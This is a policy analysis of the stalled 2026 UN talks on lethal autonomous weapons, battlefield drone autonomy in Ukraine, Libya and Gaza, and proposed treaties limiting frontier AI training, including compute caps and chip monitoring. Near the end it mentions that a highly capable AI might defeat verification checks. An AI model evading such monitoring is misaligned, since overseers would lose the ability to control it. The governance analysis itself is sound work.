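Press accounts disagree about what France and Germany wanted in November 2026. An NPR report published by WGCU, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, included them among at least 50 countries seeking a strict timetable for binding rules. According to the *Guardian*, they wanted only a political document. Politico reported that France sought a partly binding text and Germany something less definite than a protocol.

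France and Germany's own statements fit Politico's version best. Both joined the declaration of 5 September 2025 that the expert group's text was ready for negotiation, as Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* notes. That committed them to start negotiating on a text whose legal force was still undecided, not to accept a wholly binding protocol. They had promoted a political declaration in 2018, so their position had moved towards negotiations, but not necessarily as far as NPR described.

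Two EU diplomats told Politico in 2026 that Britain was resisting binding rules. Britain had also not joined the 2025 declaration, though that alone would not prove that it opposed a treaty.

### Other explanations for the stall

Military interest best explains which governments objected. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, the SIPRI researcher Blanchard writes that the weapons attract militaries because they can operate where an enemy jams the radio link, help armies that are short of soldiers, and, if they are cheap, cost little to lose. NPR also found that the resistance came from states already developing and using partly autonomous weapons. But military interest does not settle a government's position, since France and Germany have large arms industries and were still prepared to negotiate.

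The claim that existing law suffices is a weaker explanation, at least for Russia. A government that sincerely holds this view could accept a document that only restates the law. By Friday afternoon in November, the draft on the screen would have allowed mainly such a restatement, yet Russia reportedly still refused to "negotiate". The September text also dropped some existing law, narrowing its scope from international law as a whole to humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch's account in Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*. The American position fits the legal argument better, because guidelines could explain existing duties without adding to them. But a government that wants freedom to develop the weapons would also prefer guidelines, so the American motive is unclear from the argument.

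Disputes over definitions took up time. In October 2025, *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Liu, 2025) still listed the description of the weapons and human control as the main disagreements and said the group might fail to reach consensus. The group agreed on a description eleven months later, but the states parties then failed to open negotiations, so the lack of a definition cannot have been the decisive obstacle by November 2026. Some governments may have accepted the description because it did not yet lead to a treaty.

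Verification is difficult because the same drone could fly with or without autonomous targeting, and a software update could switch between them, so inspectors would learn little from looking at the aircraft. But states adopted the CCW's ban on blinding lasers without an inspection system. In November 2026, they argued over whether to "negotiate" before any serious bargaining over inspections. Doubts about cheating may have made governments warier, but there is little sign that these doubts decided the outcome.

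Some scholars look instead at how campaigners made their case. *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’*, by the political scientist Charli Carpenter in World Politics Review, discusses Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer's point that campaigners could object to the weapons in several ways. They could argue that the weapons would harm civilians, or that a machine should never kill a person even if it always identifies soldiers correctly. They could seek to ban all autonomous weapons or only those aimed at people. Disagreement among campaigners made it easier for reluctant states to confuse the issue. Campaigners against landmines could also point to people already injured, while much of the harm from autonomous weapons was still a forecast when Carpenter wrote, after the 2021 conference.

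This may explain why support grew slowly, but it does not explain the veto. In 2018, 26 of 88 participating states favoured a complete ban, according to Meduza. By 2021, 68 states wanted some kind of legal instrument, and at the midpoint of the 2026 conference 98 supported a binding one. These counts measure different demands, but the later ones show that the campaign could win over governments, though not those with the strongest reasons to refuse.

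Carpenter thought campaigners used the CCW mainly to recruit sympathetic states and did not expect to persuade the veto players. After the 2021 conference, she predicted that the process would soon leave Geneva. The talks were still there five years later, partly because no government took on hosting separate treaty negotiations.

In his 2026 article, Blanchard blames the stall on the debate as well as the weapons. He argues that framing the choice as a treaty or nothing hid options between the two and perhaps some agreement. On the final night, delegates offered Russia several such options, and it still refused to negotiate. A more flexible debate might have helped earlier, and flexibility probably helped bring the United States into the final compromise, but it did not remove the main objection.

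The breakdown in relations between Russia and the West explains the procedural fights better than it explains the opposition to a treaty. Russia traces the dispute over observers to meetings in 2022 and 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But Russia had already opposed negotiations in 2018, and the 2021 Review Conference failed two months before the invasion. In September 2026, Russia and the United States took the same side in many drafting disputes. Better relations might have saved the talks a lot of time without changing either government's view of binding rules.

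### The case for consensus

Defenders of consensus argue that the military powers take part only because nobody can outvote them. The expert group's report of September 2026 partly supports this argument. The United States and Russia both accepted its description of autonomous weapons, which critics can later quote back to them. A majority could have written a stricter report, but those governments could have dismissed it more easily.

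States have also made law by consensus. In 1995 they adopted Protocol IV, which prohibits the use of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently and bans any transfer of them. It entered into force on 30 July 1998. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and aim weapons. Natalie Nunn, writing for the Lieber Institute, treats the protocol as a model for regulating autonomous weapons because it banned one unacceptable use of a technology and left the rest alone. But armies had hardly begun to use blinding lasers, so they gave up little. Giving up autonomous weapons that target soldiers could be a far greater military sacrifice.

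Protocol V requires states to mark and clear shells, bombs and other munitions that remain after fighting, and to cooperate in doing so. The 2001 Review Conference set up an expert group and put a Dutch ambassador, Chris Sanders, in charge of the subject. In December 2002 the states parties told the group to negotiate "an instrument", without specifying that it would be binding, and a year later they adopted a binding protocol. This is an encouraging precedent for the equally vague instrument of November 2026, although the 2002 mandate, unlike the current one, contained the word "negotiate".

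States parties to the CCW have agreed on several pieces of law since the 1995 laser ban. They strengthened the rules on mines in 1996, extended the convention to civil wars in 2001, and adopted Protocol V in 2003. Accounts of the CCW often overlook these agreements. NPR, for example, named the laser ban as a success of consensus and added that "other agreements have proved elusive". Critics are right, though, that the CCW has produced no new protocol in the 23 years since Protocol V.

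Nunn concludes from Protocol V that states that cannot agree to ban a weapon may still agree on duties that reduce its harm, such as recording how an autonomous system was set up and sharing information after an attack that kills civilians. The September report dropped its references to traceability, so even this modest approach met resistance.

Small and medium-sized states can also use the consensus rule to block proposals. In 2011 about fifty governments refused a US-backed draft CCW protocol on cluster munitions because they objected that it would permit some weapons already banned by a treaty made outside the CCW. In that case, the consensus rule helped them protect the stricter standard.

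### What majority voting would have changed

Majority voting would probably have opened negotiations in November 2026. A simple majority of the 128 states parties is 65, and 70 had already said they were ready to negotiate on the expert group's text. A two-thirds majority would have required 86 votes if every party voted. The 98 supporters of a binding instrument would have been enough if at least 86 of them belonged to the convention and kept their position.

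At meetings of the treaty banning cluster munitions, two-thirds of the states present and voting can decide matters of substance, and a simple majority can decide procedure, according to rules published by UNODA. Under such rules, a vote could have settled Russia's objection to observers on the first morning. Supporters would also have had less reason to give up the words "negotiate" and "protocol" overnight.

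Votes on a treaty might not have matched these counts exactly. Some governments may promise support more freely when they expect Russia to block the result, and they might have been more careful if their vote could have started a real negotiation. The objectors could have stayed to soften the text, as opponents do before votes in the General Assembly, or left the talks.

A majority vote could have produced a protocol with prohibitions, perhaps within two years. But each state decides for itself whether to join, so Russia, the United States and the other main military powers could have stayed out and kept using the prohibited weapons.

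## Did autonomous drones outpace the diplomats in Ukraine and Gaza?

Autonomous drones clearly outpaced the diplomats in one respect. By 2025 Ukrainian units were making daily use of drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots, while the Geneva talks had produced only principles and a draft. The evidence that drones in Ukraine have chosen their own targets is much weaker. In Gaza, journalists described Israeli systems that recommended targets to people, so those systems are probably not autonomous weapons.

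### Twelve years side by side

The right-hand column covers attack drones and targeting software, but not older automatic weapons such as the guns warships use against incoming missiles.

| Year | What the talks had agreed | What sources documented in use |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | No rules; informal meetings only | No well-documented attack by a drone that chose its own target |
| 2017 | Humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons | None known |
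| 2018 | Ten guiding principles | None known |
| 2019 | An eleventh principle | None known |
| 2020 | Nothing new | Libya: Turkish-made drones able to attack without a link to an operator |
| 2021 | No negotiating mandate | A UN panel published the Libyan evidence |
| 2022 | More talks | Ukraine: both armies used remotely piloted drones widely |
| 2023 | A mandate to draft elements | Gaza: reports of software that recommended targets |
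| 2024 | First rolling text | Ukraine: a test in which drones reportedly chose and killed soldiers, which became public in 2026 |
| 2025 | Revised rolling text | Ukraine: over 1,000 combat flights by one drone that can follow a target alone |
| 2026 | Non-binding elements, then a mandate to "elaborate" | Ukraine: automated guidance in many attack drones |

In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the chair of the expert group, still described the danger as a future one. "We will be overtaken by technological developments," he told Reuters, in a report The Straits Times published as *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*.

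### The UN panel on Libya

The most authoritative evidence comes from Libya. In March 2021, the UN panel monitoring the arms embargo there reported that forces of the Tripoli government had pursued retreating troops and supply convoys in 2020 (United Nations, 2021). It said the forces used remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", a small Turkish drone. The panel wrote that these weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

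The panel did not identify a strike or victim. Its sentence about the retreat also covers ordinary armed drones, so it doesn't show that a Kargu-2 attacked on its own. The panel relied partly on confidential military sources, which outsiders cannot check. It also listed a Harpy, the Israeli radar-hunting drone, among the arms that reached the same side, but named no supplier.

### Remote piloting in Ukraine

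Most drones in the Ukraine war are flown remotely by a pilot who watches a video feed and steers until the drone hits something or jamming cuts the signal. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a 2025 newsletter article, relays commanders' estimates that drones cause up to 70 to 80 per cent of casualties, counting all drones, whatever their degree of autonomy. Drones under full human control still caused most of the casualties in January 2026, according to VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu*, a Vietnamese account of foreign reporting from the front.

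Ukrainian ground drones completed more than 30,000 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January (Farrell, 2026, *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*). The total, which includes supply runs and evacuations of the wounded, shows how fast an army can adopt robots in wartime, but not how many of them select targets.

### Guidance in the last stretch of flight

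With automated guidance, which Ukrainian pilots call target lock, a person picks the target on a screen and the software keeps the drone on course if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones have it. El HuffPost published the story in Spanish as *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*.

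VTC News recounts one such attack, near the Russian-held village of Borysivka. Two pilots had already lost ordinary drones to jamming. A third, who goes by Lipa, flew a drone called the Bumblebee toward a warehouse that a Russian drone team seemed to be using. After his navigator confirmed the target, Lipa handed control to the software. The drone lost its link on the way down but still hit the outer wall. A second drone filmed the explosion, but nobody could tell whether it had injured anyone.

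The Bumblebee's manufacturer recorded more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025, and pilots said the number had since grown several times over. The manufacturer has a product to promote, but the pilots' account and Russian interest in the drone make regular use credible. Russian technical intelligence examined a captured Bumblebee in two reports and expected the technology to spread.

Russia is building similar systems, and international weapons researchers have confirmed that both sides put AI into drones. There are no comparable public figures for Russian flights.

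Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Operation Spiderweb, is harder to classify. According to UNIAN, Ukraine said its drones hit 41 aircraft. It also said that some drones used AI to continue along a planned route after losing their signal, and that their warheads armed themselves when the drones detected targets. People had chosen the bases and planned the routes, but on this account a machine identified the targets at the last step. These are official claims, and Ukraine had reason to make its technology look good.

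### Targets that the machine selects

The main claim that drones in Ukraine have killed people without a human choosing the targets comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. In June 2026 he told *New Scientist* about a test around mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Ten drones cut their communications, searched an area and attacked what they found, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Operators later flew other drones over the site and saw that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck.

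Kokhanovskyy's account is specific, but he develops drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his statements the only evidence of soldiers dying this way. The article also reports that Ukraine's defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage. But it also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, which is hard to reconcile with a ban. It is also unclear whether the ministry's rule existed in 2024.

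The closest equivalent for Russia is a June 2025 statement from its enemy, Ukraine's military intelligence service, that a Russian attack drone called the V2U could search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian analysts infer this capability from captured parts, which do not show how Russian crews use the drone.

Ukrainian experts in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* describe something between the two methods. An operator directs a drone to an area, and if the link fails, the drone searches for and identifies the target itself. One expert expected operators to remain necessary for years, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error and threaten civilians or its own side. Such a drone still comes close to the expert group's description of an autonomous weapon, depending on how precisely the operator specified the target.

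### Why the accounts disagree

The Red Cross called autonomous weapons "already a reality" in its June 2026 paper for the Review Conference, and SIPRI researcher Blanchard wrote that they were causing daily casualties in Ukraine. But NPR reported in November that AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine and Gaza were "still controlled remotely by humans". Zhluktenko also said that all the systems now on the battlefield largely keep a human in the loop.

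Much of this disagreement is probably about which drones count as autonomous. If target lock is enough, daily casualties are plausible. On the chair's reading of the September 2026 text, however, a drone that pursues the particular vehicle its pilot chose would not count. Blanchard's article gives no figures or individual strikes that would show which definition he meant.

Outsiders can't tell from footage of an explosion whether a pilot or a program chose the target. A drone that flies without a data link may leave no operator log or video feed, as Gerald Mako points out in Small Wars Journal. He adds that a software update can change what a weapon does within a week. An investigator would need the drone's settings at launch, the orders to its crew and any surviving records, which an army at war has little reason to release.

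### The Israeli systems in Gaza

The best-known reports on Gaza concern software that listed potential targets. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some of the officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases. Abraham had reported in November 2023 on another system, the Gospel, which recommended buildings to strike.

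The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. The officers Abraham interviewed and the military agree that people approved the strikes, but disagree about how carefully they did so. The consistent accounts from several insiders are serious evidence, but outsiders have not been able to examine the software or the approval records.

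Lavender does not fit the usual description of an autonomous weapon because, at least formally, the person who approves a name and then orders an air strike selects the target. Stop Killer Robots also distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons. Its statement, published as Sharing4Good's *Cross-regional group of states ready to start treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons*, refers to reports of weapons with "concerning levels of autonomy" in both Ukraine and Gaza, and lists decision-support systems in Gaza as another problem.

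Gaza is still relevant to human control because approval can become a formality. The French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde warned that an operator may endorse a machine's recommendation without exercising judgement, according to UA.News' *Geneva to discuss restrictions on autonomous lethal weapons*. Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh goes further in UNITED24 Media, calling the idea of a human in the loop "nonsensical" because operators are under pressure to defer to a faster system. He is right about the pressure, but it doesn't make requiring human approval pointless. An army can give its officers more time and require a second source before a strike, and investigators can later check whether it did.

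### Did fielding harden the opposition?

Before the November conference, campaigners argued that states should act before autonomous weapons "become entrenched in military practice" (Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International, quoted by Human Rights Watch). If deployment had created the resistance to a treaty, the main opponents should have become more hostile to one as the weapons spread.

The record gives limited support to the idea that autonomous drones outpaced the diplomats. In December 2021, two months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Human Rights Watch already held Russia, the United States, India and Israel primarily responsible for blocking negotiations. At the time, the United States was proposing two years of work on a "code of conduct". In 2026 it proposed five years of work on guidelines, which is slower but not very different in substance.

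Some votes did harden. Israel abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution and was one of five states that opposed the October 2026 text, according to The Straits Times. But the 2026 text also asked for more, which could explain the change without the battlefield. Türkiye supplied the Kargu-2 to Libya, according to the UN panel. In September 2026 it told the expert group that nothing in the group's report should limit legitimate research or industrial activity, or require states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. Türkiye has an obvious interest in protecting its export industry, but its statement counts as hardening only if its earlier positions were milder.

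Support for a treaty grew over the same years. In 2021, Human Rights Watch counted 40 countries calling for new law to ban and restrict the weapons, and in May 2025 it counted more than 120. Regional conferences and years of campaigning helped, and news from Ukraine may have too, but nobody has separated the effects.

Ukraine is the most interesting case because it has more experience with these drones than almost any other country and urgently needs them. It abstained in the General Assembly in December 2024. At the November 2026 conference, it was among the states that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one, according to a *Guardian* report relayed by RBC-Ukraine and LB.ua. Both outlets rely on that one report, and being "willing to accept" a protocol signals little commitment. The same list includes China and Iran, which had abstained in New York the month before.

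Ukraine also risked little. Russia was likely to block a binding mandate, and Ukraine could have declined to join any protocol that emerged. Ukraine's own rules reportedly require human verification already, so a treaty with that requirement might have constrained Russia more than Ukraine. Still, Ukraine did not reject new law while fighting for survival, which weakens the argument that states under attack will always reject limits.

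### Could an earlier treaty have restrained these uses?

The answer depends on what the treaty covered. Under the Red Cross's two-tier approach, states would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others:

- **Remotely piloted drones** would be outside the treaty. These include most of the drones that have killed people in Ukraine. NPR, in the version KPBS published, cites a UN finding that drones caused 80 per cent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and says people still controlled the semi-autonomous drones in use.
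- **Target lock** would probably be outside it too, if a person had picked the individual target shortly before impact.
- **Attacks like Spiderweb** might fall under the restrictions. Negotiators would have to decide whether "the aircraft on this base" is specific enough to count as a human choice.
- **The test near Chasiv Yar**, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy described it, is the clearest candidate for a ban, because the drones looked for people to kill.
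- **Lavender and the Gospel** would be outside a treaty on autonomous weapons. The ordinary rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to strikes based on their recommendations.

Timing would have limited the effect as well. Protocol V took the states parties about a year to negotiate and three more to enter into force. At that pace, a new protocol whose negotiations opened in December 2021 would have entered into force near the end of 2025, after the reported test, Spiderweb and the Bumblebee's first 1,000 flights. If negotiations had opened in late 2018, it would have entered into force around the end of 2022, early enough to matter.

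Russia would also have had to join. It opposed negotiations in 2018, so an early treaty would most likely have gone ahead without it, and Ukraine might then have stayed out or regretted joining. Several European states that were at peace have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feel threatened by Russia. Under both that treaty and the CCW, a state that withdraws during a war remains bound until the fighting ends, which might have discouraged Ukraine from consenting to a protocol.

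Libya is another reason for caution, because a legally binding Security Council arms embargo did not keep the Kargu-2 out. The UN panel listed the drone's delivery as a Turkish violation of that embargo.

Delay therefore probably did not cause most of the deaths that campaigners mention when they talk about drones. More likely, it meant that diplomats missed the chance to set a standard before armies and companies had invested in a different one. Manufacturers now sell guidance modules that fit several models of drone, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can buy or build autonomous weapons. The ICRC also argues for early action, citing the ban on blinding lasers. Brazil's delegate told the November conference that autonomous weapons were already in use and that the rules were therefore late.

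### Does battlefield experience make better rules?

Waiting may also have had a benefit, because negotiators writing a treaty in 2016 would have been guessing about the technology. They might have required a permanent link between operator and weapon, a rule that jamming in Ukraine would soon have made unworkable. The war has shown more precisely which uses are riskier. A drone that follows a chosen vehicle for its last few seconds has little time to go wrong, while one that searches an area for an hour may find a farmer or a surrendering soldier. The December 2025 draft included limits on duration, area and type of target, which address the greater risk of long searches.

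Blanchard describes officials who favour this kind of gradual rule-making, in which guidance and political declarations influence behaviour and prepare the way for later law. Mako wants the United States to push for standards on testing, evaluation and accountability instead of a total ban that its adversaries might ignore. Both approaches would let states revise the rules as they learn.

But experience improves rules only if negotiators can find out what happened. The reported test near Chasiv Yar became public only after two years, when a developer, not a government, disclosed it. The expert group had more battlefield evidence in September 2026 than at any earlier session, yet it removed the references to reliability and traceability from its text. States could get more from the next two years by recording how their systems chose targets and giving the expert group a summary that includes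 the failures. They could do this without a treaty, though an army that fears helping its enemy would probably leave out the most useful details.

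## How far does the comparison with frontier AI hold?

The comparison holds best for the politics, because in both cases the governments that lead in the technology would have to give up the most. It is weakest on verification, because inspectors can count the scarce chips and large data centres that frontier AI depends on, but can learn little from a drone's hardware about whether it will choose its own targets.

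| Feature | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Makers | Many armies and suppliers, some of them cheap | A few companies, mostly in the United States and China |
| What inspectors can count | Drones, but not how the software will use them | AI chips, data centres and large training runs |
| Restraint if others defect | Spares the people one's own army would have endangered, at a military cost | Buys months, if the danger is a system that threatens everyone |
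| Who bears the harm | Mainly soldiers and civilians in war zones | Potentially everyone, including the developer's own country |
| How definitions age | Slowly, if they describe what a weapon does | Quickly, if they rely on computing power |
| Civilian value | Little for the attack function itself | Very large |

### Makers, victims and users

The most detailed treaty draft for frontier AI is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think superintelligence, by which they mean AI far more capable than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. The plan depends on there being few developers. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could bring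 in nearly everyone else. No two governments have that much influence over autonomous weapons, since companies already sell guidance modules that fit several kinds of drone.

Having only a few frontier AI developers makes them easier to monitor but not necessarily easier to control, because they are private companies. The international body that oversees the ban on chemical weapons published a report on AI in March 2026, but it cannot compel a company in San Francisco to submit its safety tests for outside review, as Tech Policy Press' *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* points out. Older models also cannot be recalled. By MIRI's count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above its proposed limit by mid-2025, and many had released the weights, the files needed to run a model. The draft therefore tries only to stop people from substantially retraining these models.

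The two technologies also differ in what one country's restraint achieves. An army that gives up autonomous weapons makes some people safer even if its enemy keeps its own. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused frontier AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. A joint pause by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years.

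However, if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, a state that defects also endangers itself, so it has a selfish reason to cooperate. That reason will persuade only leaders who share the belief. In a 2023 survey that the draft cites, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. This shows serious concern among researchers, but also wide disagreement.

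An agreement on frontier AI would restrict civilian technology much more than one on autonomous weapons. A weapons rule can forbid a method of attack without affecting farm drones. MIRI's draft would exempt uses such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but it would stop companies from making their general models more capable. MIRI accepts that this would forgo benefits, give up the American lead and impose costs on financial markets. Finance ministries and investors, as well as armies, would therefore have reasons to resist.

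### What inspectors could learn from a drone

Inspectors who took apart an attack drone might find a camera, a processor, a radio and an explosive charge. The same parts could be used for remote piloting, locking onto a target or searching for targets without a pilot, so they would not show which of these the drone can do. A copy of the software would show that, but only until the next update.

Permanently fixing the software would not solve the verification problem either, because a crew may choose the area, duration and types of target shortly before launch. To check limits on these choices, inspectors would have to accompany the unit in wartime or trust the army's own records.

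Inspectors of older weapons could often rely on size. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they could weigh vehicles leaving certain plants that were big enough to hold a banned missile, and x-ray some of them. Autonomous targeting adds no weight that a scale would detect. Natalie Nunn writes for the Lieber Institute that soldiers can map and clear a minefield, but targeting practices spread through software, military doctrine and supply chains, and leave no physical object to remove.

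### What the treaty drafts would limit

Most frontier AI proposals start with training, the process that creates a model, because it takes enormous amounts of computing. They measure this computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. MIRI proposes to ban any training run above 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations.

Three other proposals use different combinations of limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium based on computing power. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI Safety Treaty Paper Out* presents a treaty that would pause development only when government safety institutes judged the risk unacceptable. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* describes a licensing plan by the campaign group ControlAI.

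| Proposal | What it would limit | Threshold | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues | Large training runs, research towards superintelligence and undeclared clusters of chips | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, or 10²³ for retraining existing models; approval needed above 10²² | Chip tracking, inspectors on site, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence services |
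| Global compute cap, by Miotti and Wasil | Dangerous AI development | Two levels of computing power, a "Moratorium Threshold" and a "Danger Threshold" | Principles taken partly from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties |
| Conditional treaty, by the Existential Risk Observatory | Further development once the risk is unacceptable | The judgement of AI safety institutes | The institutes' assessments |
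| A Narrow Path, by ControlAI | Superintelligence, self-improving AI and deployment without a valid safety case | Computing thresholds and licences | National regulators able to stop training, revoke licences and dissolve companies |

The conditional treaty would restrict models based on their danger, while a computing limit uses size as a proxy for danger. MIRI's researchers say they would also prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict its abilities before training. A safety institute that tests a finished model may therefore discover the danger too late. A computing limit avoids this problem, but it also stops large models that would have been harmless.

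MIRI's draft cites the CCW's ban on blinding lasers as a precedent for acting before a weapon exists. But it treats the ban's wording as too weak for its own purpose, because the ban does not prevent states from testing such a weapon or making one by accident. The draft calls for states to stop well before superintelligence, since nobody knows which step would produce it.

Under their draft, a company planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over its training code and give inspectors supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The two countries would also form the first executive council, which would decide by consensus. MIRI's *Summary*, published in May 2026, keeps the thresholds and the unanimity rule. The draft thus gives two states the kind of veto that 128 states hold in Geneva.

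### What monitoring chips could catch

The draft measures computing capacity in Nvidia H100 chips, which are common in AI. Any cluster with more capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected.

At the low numerical precision that Scher and colleagues assume, and with the chip busy half the time, one H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. The length of a training run is then

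time in seconds ≈ operations ÷ (number of chips × 10¹⁵).

Sixteen chips would reach 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in about two years. The next table applies the same calculation to larger clusters, assuming equal efficiency, and adds the MIRI researchers' judgement of how easily others could find them.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the banned 10²⁴ operations | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
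| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Hard to hide, because of its size and electricity use |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Intelligence services could probably find it |
| 1,000 | About 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Probably difficult to find |
| 16 | About 2 years | The owner need not declare it |

A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the ban in less than two weeks, and the draft leaves it uncertain whether anyone would find it. At 2025 prices the chips would cost about $31 million, which many governments and companies could afford. One such run would not necessarily be dangerous, because the draft sets the limit below the level at which 2025 methods were expected to become dangerous. But the chance that a run would go undetected is a serious gap if the limit is supposed to bind states that distrust each other.

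The best way to find rogue data centres is to track chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart recommend this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) because they think the buildings would be difficult to detect. Tracking is easier because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them. But China is developing its own supply chain, and inspectors would still have to find the chips that companies bought before a treaty.

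Baker and colleagues list further checks in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Satellites could detect heat from a hidden data centre, suppliers could disclose what they sold, and inspectors could check a building against its plans for secret rooms. If a cheat divided the work among small sites, satellites and site inspections would be less useful, but whistleblowers and records of who had held each chip could still expose the cheating.

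Inspectors would also need to know what the declared chips were doing. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one. A treaty could therefore let a data centre run finished models but require it to use cables too slow for training. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. Constant surveillance has a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras to monitor nuclear sites. MIRI's researchers adopt an estimate that reliable monitoring devices inside the chips might take two to five years to develop. Inspectors would need physical access until those devices were ready.

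Some activities would leave little trace in a count of chips:

- **New methods.** A researcher may find a way to train the same model with far less computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can currently advance the frontier and that they need computing power to test ideas, which gives inspectors something to monitor. It also expects AI to automate much of this research, so watching the people may become less useful.
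- **Harmful uses of permitted models.** A data centre can run a legal model for a hospital or for an army planning a cyberattack. The number of chips would not show which.
- **AI that does research.** MIRI's researchers wrote that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence substantially just by running. Models have improved since, so this is one of the parts of the plan most exposed to delay. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it may be very hard to build checks that a highly capable AI could not defeat.

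The advantage over drones thus applies mainly to the size and location of training. If a treaty regulated how governments use their models, inspectors would face the same problem as with drones.

### How much can change in two years

In November 2026 the CCW gave its expert group until 2028 to work out an instrument. Frontier AI could change a great deal in that time. Historically, the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. Over a two-year mandate that makes

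3² = 9.

By the end, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow a model that would have needed about 9 × 10²⁴ at the start. That is more than twice the computing used for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025.

Developers have also increased the computing they use. In a 2024 study that MIRI's draft also cites, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that computing for frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, developers would use 16 to 25 times as much after two years. Combined with the ninefold gain in efficiency, this would be equivalent to using 144 to 225 times as much computing with the methods available at the outset. These figures are extrapolations from older trends, and a hundredfold increase in computing does not make a model a hundred times more capable. But they show why a number fixed when talks began might be badly out of date by the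 time they ended.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China at around seven months. If that gap held, Chinese developers would match the best American models of November 2026 by about June 2027, when most of the expert group's mandate would still remain. A state must give a year's notice to leave the CCW. Finke recommends four months for an AI agreement, because a frontier data centre has been built in about that time and a state should be able to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

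An agreement can allow for this pace by making its limits easy to change. States took 16 years to revise the CCW's 1980 rules on mines. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change a computing limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. If either the United States or China objected to a stricter limit, the looser one would return. The draft would also restrict research into better training methods. The threshold would then become outdated more slowly, but governments would have to police scientists as well as data centres.

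The Geneva description of an autonomous weapon needs less frequent revision, because a radar-hunting drone designed decades ago and a new drone with a neural network can both meet it. Negotiators on frontier AI could also write rules about abilities, but they would then need reliable tests for those abilities.

### Does Geneva predict failure?

The strongest reason to predict failure is that governments may not want to restrict frontier AI. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. Armies could do without blinding lasers because they had other ways to disable an enemy. If frontier AI gives a country advantages in science, intelligence and war, it has no obvious substitute.

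The UN weapons talks in Geneva support this view, because the United States and Russia resisted demands there that were much milder than those in MIRI's draft. The draft would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres and American inspectors in Chinese ones. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* reports that critics fear Beijing would use talks as a cover for complaints about export controls. The only round of AI talks between the United States and China in Geneva, in 2024, made no meaningful progress. Private laboratories may also keep changing the problem. Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* argues that they can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

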